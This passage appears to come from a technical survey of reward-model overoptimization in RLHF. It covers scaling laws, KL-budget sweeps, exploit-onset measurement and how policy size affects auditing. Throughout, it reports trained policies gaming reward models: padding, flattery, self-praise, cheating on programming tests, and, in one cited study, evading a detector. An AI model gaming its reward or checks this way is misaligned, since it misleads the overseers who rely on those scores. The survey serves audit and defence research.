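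On this reading, regressional effects account for the difference between the proxy's slope and α, and extremal effects account for most of β. This fits the finding that β shrinks as reward models grow, since a larger model plausibly scores unfamiliar text more accurately, but the fitted curves alone can't confirm it.

The taxonomy's other two types are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, as when informative answers happen to be long. In these experiments it would look like regressional Goodhart. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

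### Heavy-tailed errors

The regressional formula assumes well-behaved noise, but a reward model's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For that case, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no drift from the reference policy, while its true quality stays no better than the reference policy's.

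The policy does this by giving a small probability to responses with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. Raising the chance of an error above 10 from one in a thousand to one in ten adds about 1.3 points of reward and 0.37 nats of KL divergence. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 points and 0.013 nats. Because the same gain takes less KL divergence as the errors get more extreme, a KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. With an exponential tail, a one-point gain takes more KL divergence as the errors get more extreme, about 0.68 nats using errors above 10 and 0.99 using errors above 1,000.

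Best-of-n seems safer here. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem, and its reward grows only as a power of log n. This makes sense because best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely. A best-of-n check could therefore miss this kind of failure.

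Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. On random token strings, the distribution was ambiguous for Starling and looked light-tailed for a smaller model. They also searched for token strings that Starling scored very highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by about 13 nats of KL and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. This is decent evidence against heavy tails but not proof, because they could search only a tiny part of the possible text.

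Kwa and colleagues also proved that light-tailed errors don't cause overoptimization if they are independent of quality. Under those conditions, true quality rises without limit as the penalty shrinks. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, since the features that produce a large error may also make the response worse, as when padding raises the score and crowds out the answer. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

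Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and found instead that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. The two papers may address different kinds of dependence. For a diagnostic run, the padding explanation is more useful because it predicts recognizable features in the bad responses.

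### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the gold rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, they prove that the improvement over the reference policy is at most

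σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget limits the gain because drifting by K nats can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). The number of comparisons limits it separately, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the data carry no information about any others. The best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above average, which caps the gain from picking the best response the data cover.

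The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 (ln 10) more nats. Drift beyond the budget brings no further improvement.

A gold model of 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit that proxy's results almost equally well. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies, which were trained on noise-free labels.

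These fits describe the peak's height, while the advice on where to stop comes from the theory. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training new policies, so their experiments leave out the strange text that a long training run can produce.

The reward model in their proof gives each response the best estimate the data allow. With prolonged optimization against such a model, the gold curve flattens instead of falling. So when a real gold curve falls, lack of data can't be the whole explanation. The trained network must be scoring some responses higher than its data justify, and those are the responses a diagnostic run is meant to find.

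### Curves outside the original setup

Wolf and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with small open models: a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and mostly eight seeds per method. In the first round, before any retraining, gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats. This supports the general shape with different models, but the gold reward still came from a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports similar declines at high KL for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the effect does not require a frozen reward model.

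Human ratings support the early part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They derived the approximation

gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL

which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. They estimate A and B from a small set of rated items before any optimization. A depends on how closely the proxy follows human ratings, and B on whether that relation weakens among high-scoring items. Their predictions beat simpler ones on items they had held back.

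Choi and colleagues checked these predictions only up to a drift of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19. They say a negative B means the gains are starting to level off and doesn't predict a fall. In a small test with training, the gain was about half of what an ideal reweighting would give at the same drift. The best evidence from human judgments that quality falls is still the older summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues.

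True quality can also be measured by whether answers are correct, without a gold model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) plots the correctness of the chosen answer for best-of-n up to 32 samples. That is only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy, so the plot could easily miss a peak at higher divergence.

True reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. A proxy almost unrelated to quality gives the policy nothing useful to learn first, so a researcher who waited for the true reward to rise and then fall would have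 missed the problem.

### Reading the curve in an audit

If gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, that is good evidence that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. A growing gap between the two is weaker evidence, because ordinary noise widens the gap even when every response is improving.

The fall is easy to miss near the peak. With the illustrative constants, doubling the KL divergence from its value at the peak lowers gold reward by only about 0.10. If individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, an auditor needs roughly 750 independent responses from each checkpoint for that drop to be twice its standard error. Scoring the same prompts at both checkpoints should reduce that number.

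Exploitation also starts before true quality peaks. Suppose that between two checkpoints a fifth of the responses become padded and lose half a point of quality each, while the rest gain half a point. Average quality still rises by 0.3 points. It peaks only when the losses begin to outweigh the gains, so the first examples of an exploit may come from checkpoints where average quality is still rising.

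The curve also doesn't identify the exploit. An average fall of 0.3 could mean that every response got slightly worse, or that one in ten lost three points and the rest stayed the same. The cause could be padding, flattery, invented citations or all three. A bias that the gold measure shares with the proxy may not show in the curve, as with Bai and colleagues' two reward models. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since their gold model is correct by definition and so can't reveal any mismatch between labels and what people want.

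## Varying the KL budget to see which exploits appear and in what order

The gold-reward curve shows when quality starts to fall, but not which exploits cause the decline. To identify them, the researcher measures each suspicious feature, such as padding or flattery, separately at a series of KL budgets and plots a curve for each. Exploits whose curves rise earlier are more likely to turn up in production, because a production run could easily reach 2 nats but may never reach 100.

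### Four ways to sweep

The most direct design is a set of separate training runs, each with its own penalty coefficient β. Stiennon and colleagues compared summarization policies this way. A chance discovery in one run can't affect the others, but results at neighboring budgets then differ because of luck as well as β. Few runs reach their optimum. With a low β, the optimum is further from the starting policy, so if every run stops after the same number of steps, the low-β runs will be the furthest from their optimum. The researcher should therefore record the KL divergence that each run reached.

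Checkpoints from a single run take much less compute, since one run with β near zero covers every budget up to its final KL divergence. But KL divergence and training time grow together. If an exploit appears at 40 nats, it may require a policy that far from its starting point, or the policy may simply have needed 100,000 samples to find it. Checkpoints from the same run also aren't independent evidence, because a policy that starts padding early will probably still be padding later.

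Best-of-n avoids both problems because it involves no training. If each response is labeled 1 when it has a feature and 0 when it doesn't, the earlier formula for a large pool of samples gives the feature's expected rate at every n smaller than the pool size. But best-of-n reaches only small KL divergences. It also uses only the ranking of the scores, so an exploit that narrowly outscores other responses becomes more frequent just as fast as one that outscores them by five points.

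A β sweep is also possible without training. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each prompt from the reference policy and weighted each one in proportion to exp(r/β), which approximates the optimal policy at that β. Trying a new β only requires recomputing the weights, and the KL divergence on the pool can be calculated exactly. They measured only rewards, but the same weights would give the rate of any feature in the responses. The pool size limits the divergence to log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which is reached when one response has all the weight.

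Gao and colleagues found that the same KL divergence has different effects under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the two sets of curves belong on separate plots. Within reinforcement learning, it would be especially informative to train one policy with a KL penalty until its divergence levels off, then compare it with the checkpoint from an unpenalized run that has the same divergence. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward was about the same in the two cases. The mix of exploits might still differ, and if it did, KL divergence alone would not determine which exploits appear.

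### Measuring features and defining onset

Before the sweep, the researcher lists the features to track and a way to detect each one, such as a token count for length or a judge's verdict for flattery. The researcher also needs to measure these features in the reference policy's outputs, which already contain some padding and flattery.

An exploit's onset is the KL divergence or training step at which its rate first exceeds a stated threshold above the reference policy's rate. The threshold needs to be fixed in advance so that researchers can't shift the onset by choosing a convenient one afterwards. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) made 325 training runs on programming problems with tests that the policy could cheat. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses cheat. That threshold works for predicting when cheating will dominate a run,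 but it's too high for an audit, where an exploit in 5% of responses already matters.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use a more careful rule in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on scores from a judge to which they had added a known bias, so they could compare the score with and without it. They count an exploit as started once both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature the bias favors are large enough. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the full range. The range for one wording exploit was steps 91 to 95, so the choice of thresholds hardly mattered. For a formatting exploit it was steps 301 to 443, so reporting a single step would have been far too precise.

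The rule should also require the rate to stay above the threshold. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classifies the emergence of exploits in reinforcement learning agents as gradual (67%), sudden (24%) or intermittent (9%). An intermittent exploit can cross the threshold once and disappear, and noise can also cause a single crossing. With 200 prompts and a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. A threshold 3 points above the reference rate, applied to 20 features at 30 checkpoints, would produce roughly 15 false crossings even if nothing had changed. Requiring three consecutive checkpoints above the threshold removes most of these.

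Some exploits never reach the threshold. The researcher should record these as "no onset by 60 nats", or whatever KL the run ended at, rather than drop them. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such runs to the last training step. That works for a median if most runs cross the threshold, but it makes an average too low.

Repeated seeds matter more here than for the gold-reward curve, because an exploit's onset can depend on when the policy first samples something rare. Deng and colleagues took ten runs of each of eight training setups and used the median onset in five runs to predict the median in the other five, with an average error of 23.5%. With five seeds, a 20% difference between two exploits' median onsets is therefore too small to show which comes first. It helps to count the runs in which each exploit came first. If the order were random, the same exploit would come first in all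 five runs about 6% of the time.

The onsets should appear on two plots, one against training step and one against KL divergence. If an exploit appears at very different steps across seeds but always at a similar KL, near 15 nats for example, its onset probably depends on how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. If the onset varies widely on both plots, it is more likely that the policy finds the exploit by chance.

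All this assumes a list of features, and some exploits will not be on it. The saved samples can still show when these began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the step, prompt, grading criteria, response and score, and compares early and late checkpoints to find what changed and when. In six runs with known biases, its best version found every exploit. Its onset estimates differed from the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the formatting exploit with the wide range. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six exploits, probably because a single self-congratulating answer may look normal unless it is compared with the policy's earlier answers.

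### The order that the optimum predicts

The closed-form optimum gives a simple account of which exploits should appear first. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β). Suppose every response is either ordinary or belongs to one of two exploits. Exploit A, which might be mild padding, has a probability of 0.05 under the reference policy and scores 1 point more than ordinary responses. Exploit B, which might be a bizarre string of praise and formatting, has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and scores 5 points more than ordinary responses.

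Producing only an exploit with base probability p costs −log p nats, which comes to 3.0 nats for A and 20.7 nats for B.

For any two kinds of response i and j, with i the rarer and higher-scoring, the optimal policy produces them equally often when

p_i · exp(r_i/β) = p_j · exp(r_j/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for β gives

β = (r_i − r_j) / log(p_j/p_i)

As β falls, A overtakes ordinary responses at 1/log(0.95/0.05), or about 0.34. B overtakes A at 4/log(0.05/10⁻⁹), or about 0.23. The same assumptions give the whole sweep:

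| β | Ordinary responses | Exploit A | Exploit B | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 13% | almost none | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% | 0.002% | 0.28 |
| 0.34 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 59% | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 23% | 66% | 12% | 3.5 |
| 0.23 | 13% | 51% | 36% | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 18.5 |

Exploit A rises to about two thirds of responses and then almost disappears as B replaces it. A researcher who looked only at the final policy would report B and miss A, although A is the exploit a production run would encounter. Much of the change happens between β = 0.25 and β = 0.2, where the KL divergence grows from 3.5 to 18.5 nats and B goes from 12% to 90% of responses. Evenly spaced values of β would skip most of this, so it's better to start with a coarse sweep and add runs wherever the KL divergence jumps.

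B already appears in 12% of responses when the divergence is only 3.5 nats, far below the 20.7 nats needed to produce it every time. KL divergence is an average over responses, so an occasional exploit adds little to it. A policy that produces B 1% of the time is only about 0.15 nats from the reference policy. The onset therefore depends heavily on the threshold used to define it. If onset means 10 percentage points above the reference rate, A's onset is at β = 0.83 and 0.07 nats, and B's is at β = 0.25 and 3.2 nats.

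Some exploits don't dominate at any β. For example, a third exploit, C, might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and an advantage of 2. When β is large, A is more common than C, and when β is small enough for C's advantage to matter, B already dominates. C never makes up more than 0.1% of the optimal policy's responses, which is too little to pass most thresholds. If the developers corrected the reward model's preference for A and B, C would become the most common kind of response at a low enough β.

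Real features are not neat groups with fixed scores, but there is a more general version. Let f be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the optimal policy's rate of f with respect to 1/β gives

d E[f] / d(1/β) = Cov(f, r)

with the covariance taken under the optimal policy at that β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also studies how KL-regularized training and best-of-n shift the expected value of an unwanted behavior. At the start of the sweep the optimal policy is the reference policy, so the features that rise first are those with the largest covariance with reward in ordinary samples. For an exploit with base probability p and advantage Δ, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δ. That is 0.0475 for A and 0.000000005 for B, so A's rate initially rises nearly ten million times as fast. A researcher can estimate these covariances for common features before any training.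 Later in the sweep the covariances change, and the reference samples become a poor guide.

### Why training can change the order

The formula accounts for every possible response, but a training run learns only from the responses it samples. A run of 600 steps with 128 responses per step draws about 77,000 samples. If the policy never changed, the chance of drawing B even once would be about 1 in 13,000. All 325 runs by Deng and colleagues drew a little over 19 million samples, which would still have only a 2% chance of including B.

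So training finds B only if intermediate outputs leading to it also score well. Suppose B combines three odd habits, each of which appears independently in one response in a thousand. A batch of 128 then contains, on average, about 0.4 responses with one of the habits. If one habit alone earns extra reward, the policy samples it within a few batches and gradually makes it common. The second habit and then the third, each still a one-in-a-thousand event, can be learned the same way. If the reward comes only when all three appear together, partial combinations give the policy no extra reward to learn from, however large B's advantage. Two exploits with the same probability and the same advantage can therefore have very different onsets.

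The learning algorithm also affects how much an exploit's score advantage matters. Because GRPO rescales the scores within each group, a single exploit among otherwise equal responses is reinforced equally whether it scores 1 point more or 5. In practice the other responses differ in score, so a larger gap does strengthen the reinforcement, but much less than in the formula, where the effect of the gap is exponential.

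In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a policy that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach onset earlier. More samples per prompt could bring onset forward, presumably because the policy found rare cheats sooner. Orderings of the same training problems chosen with the help of a simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. The closed-form optimum does not depend on the order of the problems, so this is good evidence that onset depends on the path that training takes. In another of their setups, faulty programs that happened to pass the example tests were fairly common at first, while programs with the expected answers written in were much rarer but eventually took over. These policies were exploiting loopholes in tests, though, and a learned reward model gives partial credit much more smoothly, which probably makes intermediate steps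 easier to find.

### Onsets in published runs

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to studying the order in which exploits appear. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In each run the judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for one feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular output format, or explicit self-praise. The table gives each exploit's onset step and the range of that step across thresholds.

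| Feature with a bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 91 (91–95) |
| Phrases of blessing | No exploit appeared | 68 (68–79) |
| Output format | 301 (301–443) | No exploit appeared |
| Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 460 (460–466) |

The bonus was the same size for every feature, so something else must explain the sevenfold difference in onset. Wang and colleagues used odds ratios to compare how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany success. On the instruction task the ratios were 1.09 for words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise, and the exploits appeared in that order. The order also matched on the health task, where the ratios ran from 1.02 for the earliest exploit to 0.57 for the latest.

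This fits the covariance formula well. A feature that accompanies good answers gains from both the legitimate part of the score and the bonus, while the bonus for a feature that accompanies bad answers must first outweigh their lower legitimate score. The formula also suggests that two exploits never appeared because they were very rare, as Wang and colleagues suspect, since a very rare feature has almost no covariance with anything.

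However, the evidence is weak. Three onsets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and two sets of three would both do so one time in 36. Wang and colleagues seem to have made only one run for each combination at the main bonus, although the relation also held in selected runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. For phrases of blessing, the measurement covered the first 60 steps and the onset came at step 68, so it gives little advance warning. And because each run had only one added bias, the exploits never competed with one another as A and B do.

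Exploits also differ in how fast they spread after onset. Most gained at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps, but the format exploit on the instruction task took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow growth to the difficulty of the format. When they asked the starting model to produce each feature, it managed the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. GRPO's rescaling of scores may also help explain why a larger bonus didn't speed up the format exploit.

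Beigi and colleagues measured when exploits of learned reward models appeared. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on three tasks and tracked sycophancy, excess length and cheating on programming tests. All three rates stayed near their starting values until about step 1,500 and then began to rise, with cheating rising fastest. By about step 4,000, cheating had leveled off at 59%, while the other two were still climbing. Beigi and colleagues infer that exploits emerge at a consistent phase of optimization, after the policy has learned the task. That is possible, but the rates might also have begun to rise at similar times because the three runs used the same starting model and similar settings.

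Gold reward began to fall near step 1,000 for code, 3,500 for length and 4,000 for sycophancy. The timing for length and sycophancy makes sense, because the exploit spreads for 2,000 steps or more while the policy is still improving in other ways, and for a while the longer answers really are better. The timing for code is odd, because gold reward starts to fall about 500 steps before the measured cheating begins to rise. The policy may have been exploiting something that the measure of cheating didn't cover, or the curves may be too noisy for a difference of 500 steps to mean anything. The two timings may also come from different policies, since the gold-reward curves are for ordinary PPO, whereas the cheating rates appear in the paper's account of a policy that was also being trained to evade a detector.

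*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar gap. The share of outputs that passed the true check peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the proxy check rose to 86%. Sustained exploitation began only near step 164, but reasoning about the exploit had crossed a threshold of 0.25 by about step 103, almost exactly when true performance peaked. So if gold reward falls and no matching exploit has been found, the samples from just before the fall are worth examining more closely.

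The timings from Beigi and colleagues are in training steps and can't be converted to KL. If KL grew with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues found without a KL penalty, it would be 16 times as high at step 4,000 as at step 1,000. But the three runs used different tasks and reward signals, so their KL could easily grow at different rates, and the exploit that appeared last in steps might have appeared at the lowest KL. The exploits also aren't independent. Training on sycophancy alone raised the rate of excess length from 8.1% to 35.2%, so one exploit can become more common because a related one is earning the reward.

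Tracking several features in one run would help separate these possibilities. Lamparth and colleagues tracked length, confidence and sycophancy together, with four seeds per setting, but they varied a length penalty rather than the KL budget. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, and the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence had not risen without the penalty. Like exploit C above, the overconfidence emerged only when something limited an easier way to earn reward.

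No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to track several exploits of one reward model against KL divergence and establish a general order. A universal order seems unlikely because, by the formula, the order depends on how often the reference policy already produces each exploit and how much extra reward the reward model gives it, and both change from one pair of models to another. Even with the same starting model and the same bonus, the format exploit that Wang and colleagues saw on one task never appeared on the other.

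## How policy size and the starting policy change what is found

Large policies are expensive to train, so a researcher may want to audit a reward model with a smaller policy than the one its developers plan to use. This works only if the smaller policy finds much the same exploits. Most of the published evidence is about how much policies of different sizes exploit a reward model, with very little about which exploits they use.

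### Two policy sizes against one reward model

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most visibly with best-of-n. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

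The 6-billion-parameter policy drifted less from its starting point than the smaller one did over the same number of training steps, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster. If both peaked at the same distance, the larger policy must have taken more steps to get there.

Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. In the closed-form optimum, the reference policy is the prior and the reward model's scores are the evidence. Both reference policies had learned from the same human-written answers. If extra parameters only make a policy a more accurate model of those answers, the two priors are similar, and optimizing against the same reward model should produce similar policies. They warn that a comparison of two sizes could easily miss a trend.

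The comparison also doesn't show which exploits each policy uses, and two policies with the same gap between proxy and gold reward may use different ones. Equal KL divergences don't rule this out, because each is measured from a different reference policy.

### Larger agents in simulated environments

An earlier experiment outside language models gave a more worrying result. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine reward functions, true reward fell as proxy reward rose. In four of those five cases, true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size, and the agent's behavior changed qualitatively.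 They call this a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car about to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average velocity. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little, while larger networks learn to stop the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 meters per second and slow to 25 when another car joins them. Merging gives an average velocity of 25, while stopping gives 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore earns more proxy reward, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

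Pan and colleagues also increased capability through longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. They tested each change in one task, where it tended to lower the true reward. But the effect could depend on how capability was increased. In the Atari game, longer training eventually lowered the true reward under a proxy where larger networks had not lowered it.

Several differences could explain why these agents behaved unlike Gao and colleagues' policies. The agents' reward functions were hand-written, so each loophole was a fixed feature of the task that an agent could use once it was skilled enough. The agents also learned from scratch, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write competent answers before optimization began. Pan and colleagues also compared trained agents without matching them for drift from a common starting point. A larger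 network may exploit more after a full training run simply because it has learned more, so policy size could matter a lot for a given amount of training even if it matters little at a given KL divergence.

### Smaller models and length

Some evidence from language models suggests the opposite, that small models fail sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Under the same settings, the smallest model drifted much further than the others and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and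 with one of the three methods its performance hardly declined.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of each model's drift was related to length. They sampled summaries from each trained model and fitted a straight line that predicts log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the number of tokens. The R² of the fit, which is the share of variation in the log ratio that length accounts for, was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it was higher when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to drift, relies more on simple features. The effect of small budgets fits the covariance formula, under which a common feature that already accompanies high scores should move first.

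The effect of model size is harder to interpret because direct alignment methods have no separate frozen reward model. DPO treats β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, so the policy is its own reward model. Shrinking the policy therefore also shrinks the reward model, and smaller reward models are easier to overoptimize. These runs can't show whether a small policy would rely more on length if it were trained against a fixed reward model.

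### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The best recent comparison keeps the source of reward fixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Three stronger models judged the same answers for evaluation only.

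At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint but all three stronger judges rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes. The stronger judges still scored the larger policies' answers higher, although GPT-4o-mini's rewards ended at similar levels. The stronger judges' scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one, where its run ended. These results show no sign that larger policies overoptimize sooner. However, the researchers sorted the failures into types only for the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the larger policies may have gained undeserved credit in other ways.

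Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different pattern in creative writing. They trained policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, in which a fixed judge picks the better of two new stories at every update. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the gold rating peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and near step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. For smaller policies, it peaked around step 460, close to the end of training.

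These timings are in steps, so they could still agree with Gao and colleagues' result if the larger policies drifted further per step. The gold ratings came from a model trained on votes for human-written Reddit stories, and Raychev and colleagues caution that agreeing with those votes doesn't make it reliable on stories from optimized policies. Still, an auditor who ran a 0.6-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps would probably have seen no decline, while the 8-billion-parameter policy would already have been well past its peak.

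Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence about the effect of size. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* assumes that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter and proposes a hypothesis to explain why, but doesn't measure the effect of size. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares deployed models on programming problems and finds that models that solve more of them generally cheat less, though the cheating may have moved to harder problems. Those models also differ in training as well as size. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and declined to infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, which seems right. Gao and colleagues' finding now has some support from larger and newer policies, but it describes only a few setups and isn't a general rule.

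### Why the starting policy matters apart from size

Training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples, so two starting policies of equal size can lead to different exploits. If one policy produces an exploit in 1% of its responses and the other in one per million, training will probably find it only with the first policy, even if the reward model overrates it equally in both cases.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a theoretical example with two families of starting policies. Both have the same average true reward, and each almost never writes a certain output. As a result, a reward model whose scores vary widely across one family's outputs gives nearly constant scores to the other's. Training is slow when scores hardly vary, so the better reward model for one family is the worse one for the other. In an audit, two starting policies of equal quality could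 therefore expose different errors.

Experiments with models trained from scratch show that early training can strongly shape the result of reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematical text with worked solutions in several formats, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Each model soon wrote almost all its solutions in a single format. Models with 150 million parameters usually settled on a simple style of code, while a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data settled on ordinary prose.

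Changing the training data could have the same kind of effect as changing the model's size. One 150-million-parameter model started with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, but ended up using the second. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of training data in the first format. The new model started with similar proportions but ended up using the first format, even though its solutions in the second had been more accurate. Counting the patterns in the starting policy's output is therefore useful, but it isn't enough to predict which one will dominate. Neither format was an exploit, since the reward was for correct answers, but a learned reward model could amplify a bad habit in the same way.

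Exploit rates can also differ widely between models of nearly equal size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same way, in an environment whose tests they could cheat. On separate programming problems, the cheating rates after training were 41% for a model specialized for code, 38% for a general model from the same generation, and 17% for a newer general model. The first two had rates of 4% and 3% before any of this training, and the newer model had a rate of 3% just before reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, but the largest of these three had the lowest rate. The reward came from tests, so the numbers may not carry over to learned reward models.

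*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) uses learned reward models to compare policies that write out their reasoning before answering with policies that answer directly. When a reward for the word "absolutely" was planted, the reasoning policies exploited it sooner, although both kinds ended up near the maximum rate. With an ordinary reward model, self-praise rose by 21.7 percentage points in the reasoning policies and 11.4 points in the direct-answering ones, while the reasoning policies used fewer bulleted lists. An audit with a direct-answering policy could therefore underestimate how much a reasoning model would praise itself and overestimate how often it would use bulleted lists.

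Size probably matters partly through the same mechanism, because some exploits take skill. Suppose an exploit requires a 50-token passage of fluent but false argument. A policy that picks an acceptable next token 90% of the time will complete the passage in about 0.5% of attempts, or roughly 400 times in a run of 77,000 samples. A policy that does so 70% of the time has about a 1 in 700 chance of completing it once in the same run. Repeating a phrase takes much less skill, so a small policy could easily find an exploit that relies on repetition and never find the false argument.

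### Choosing a policy for an audit

An exploit found with a small policy is a real flaw in the reward model, because the reward model gives the same text the same score whichever policy wrote it. A larger policy may not use the exploit, however. To get a first estimate of whether it will, the researcher can sample from the larger starting policy, count how often the exploit appears, and compare the scores of responses that contain it with those of other responses to the same prompts. An exploit that is common in those samples and scores well deserves attention even if the small policy took a long time to find it.

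Small runs also take much less compute. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter policy on 16 GPUs for about a day and a half, and their 32-billion-parameter policy on 32 GPUs for about four days. That is about 24 GPU-days against 128, so the compute for one large run would cover about five small runs with different seeds.

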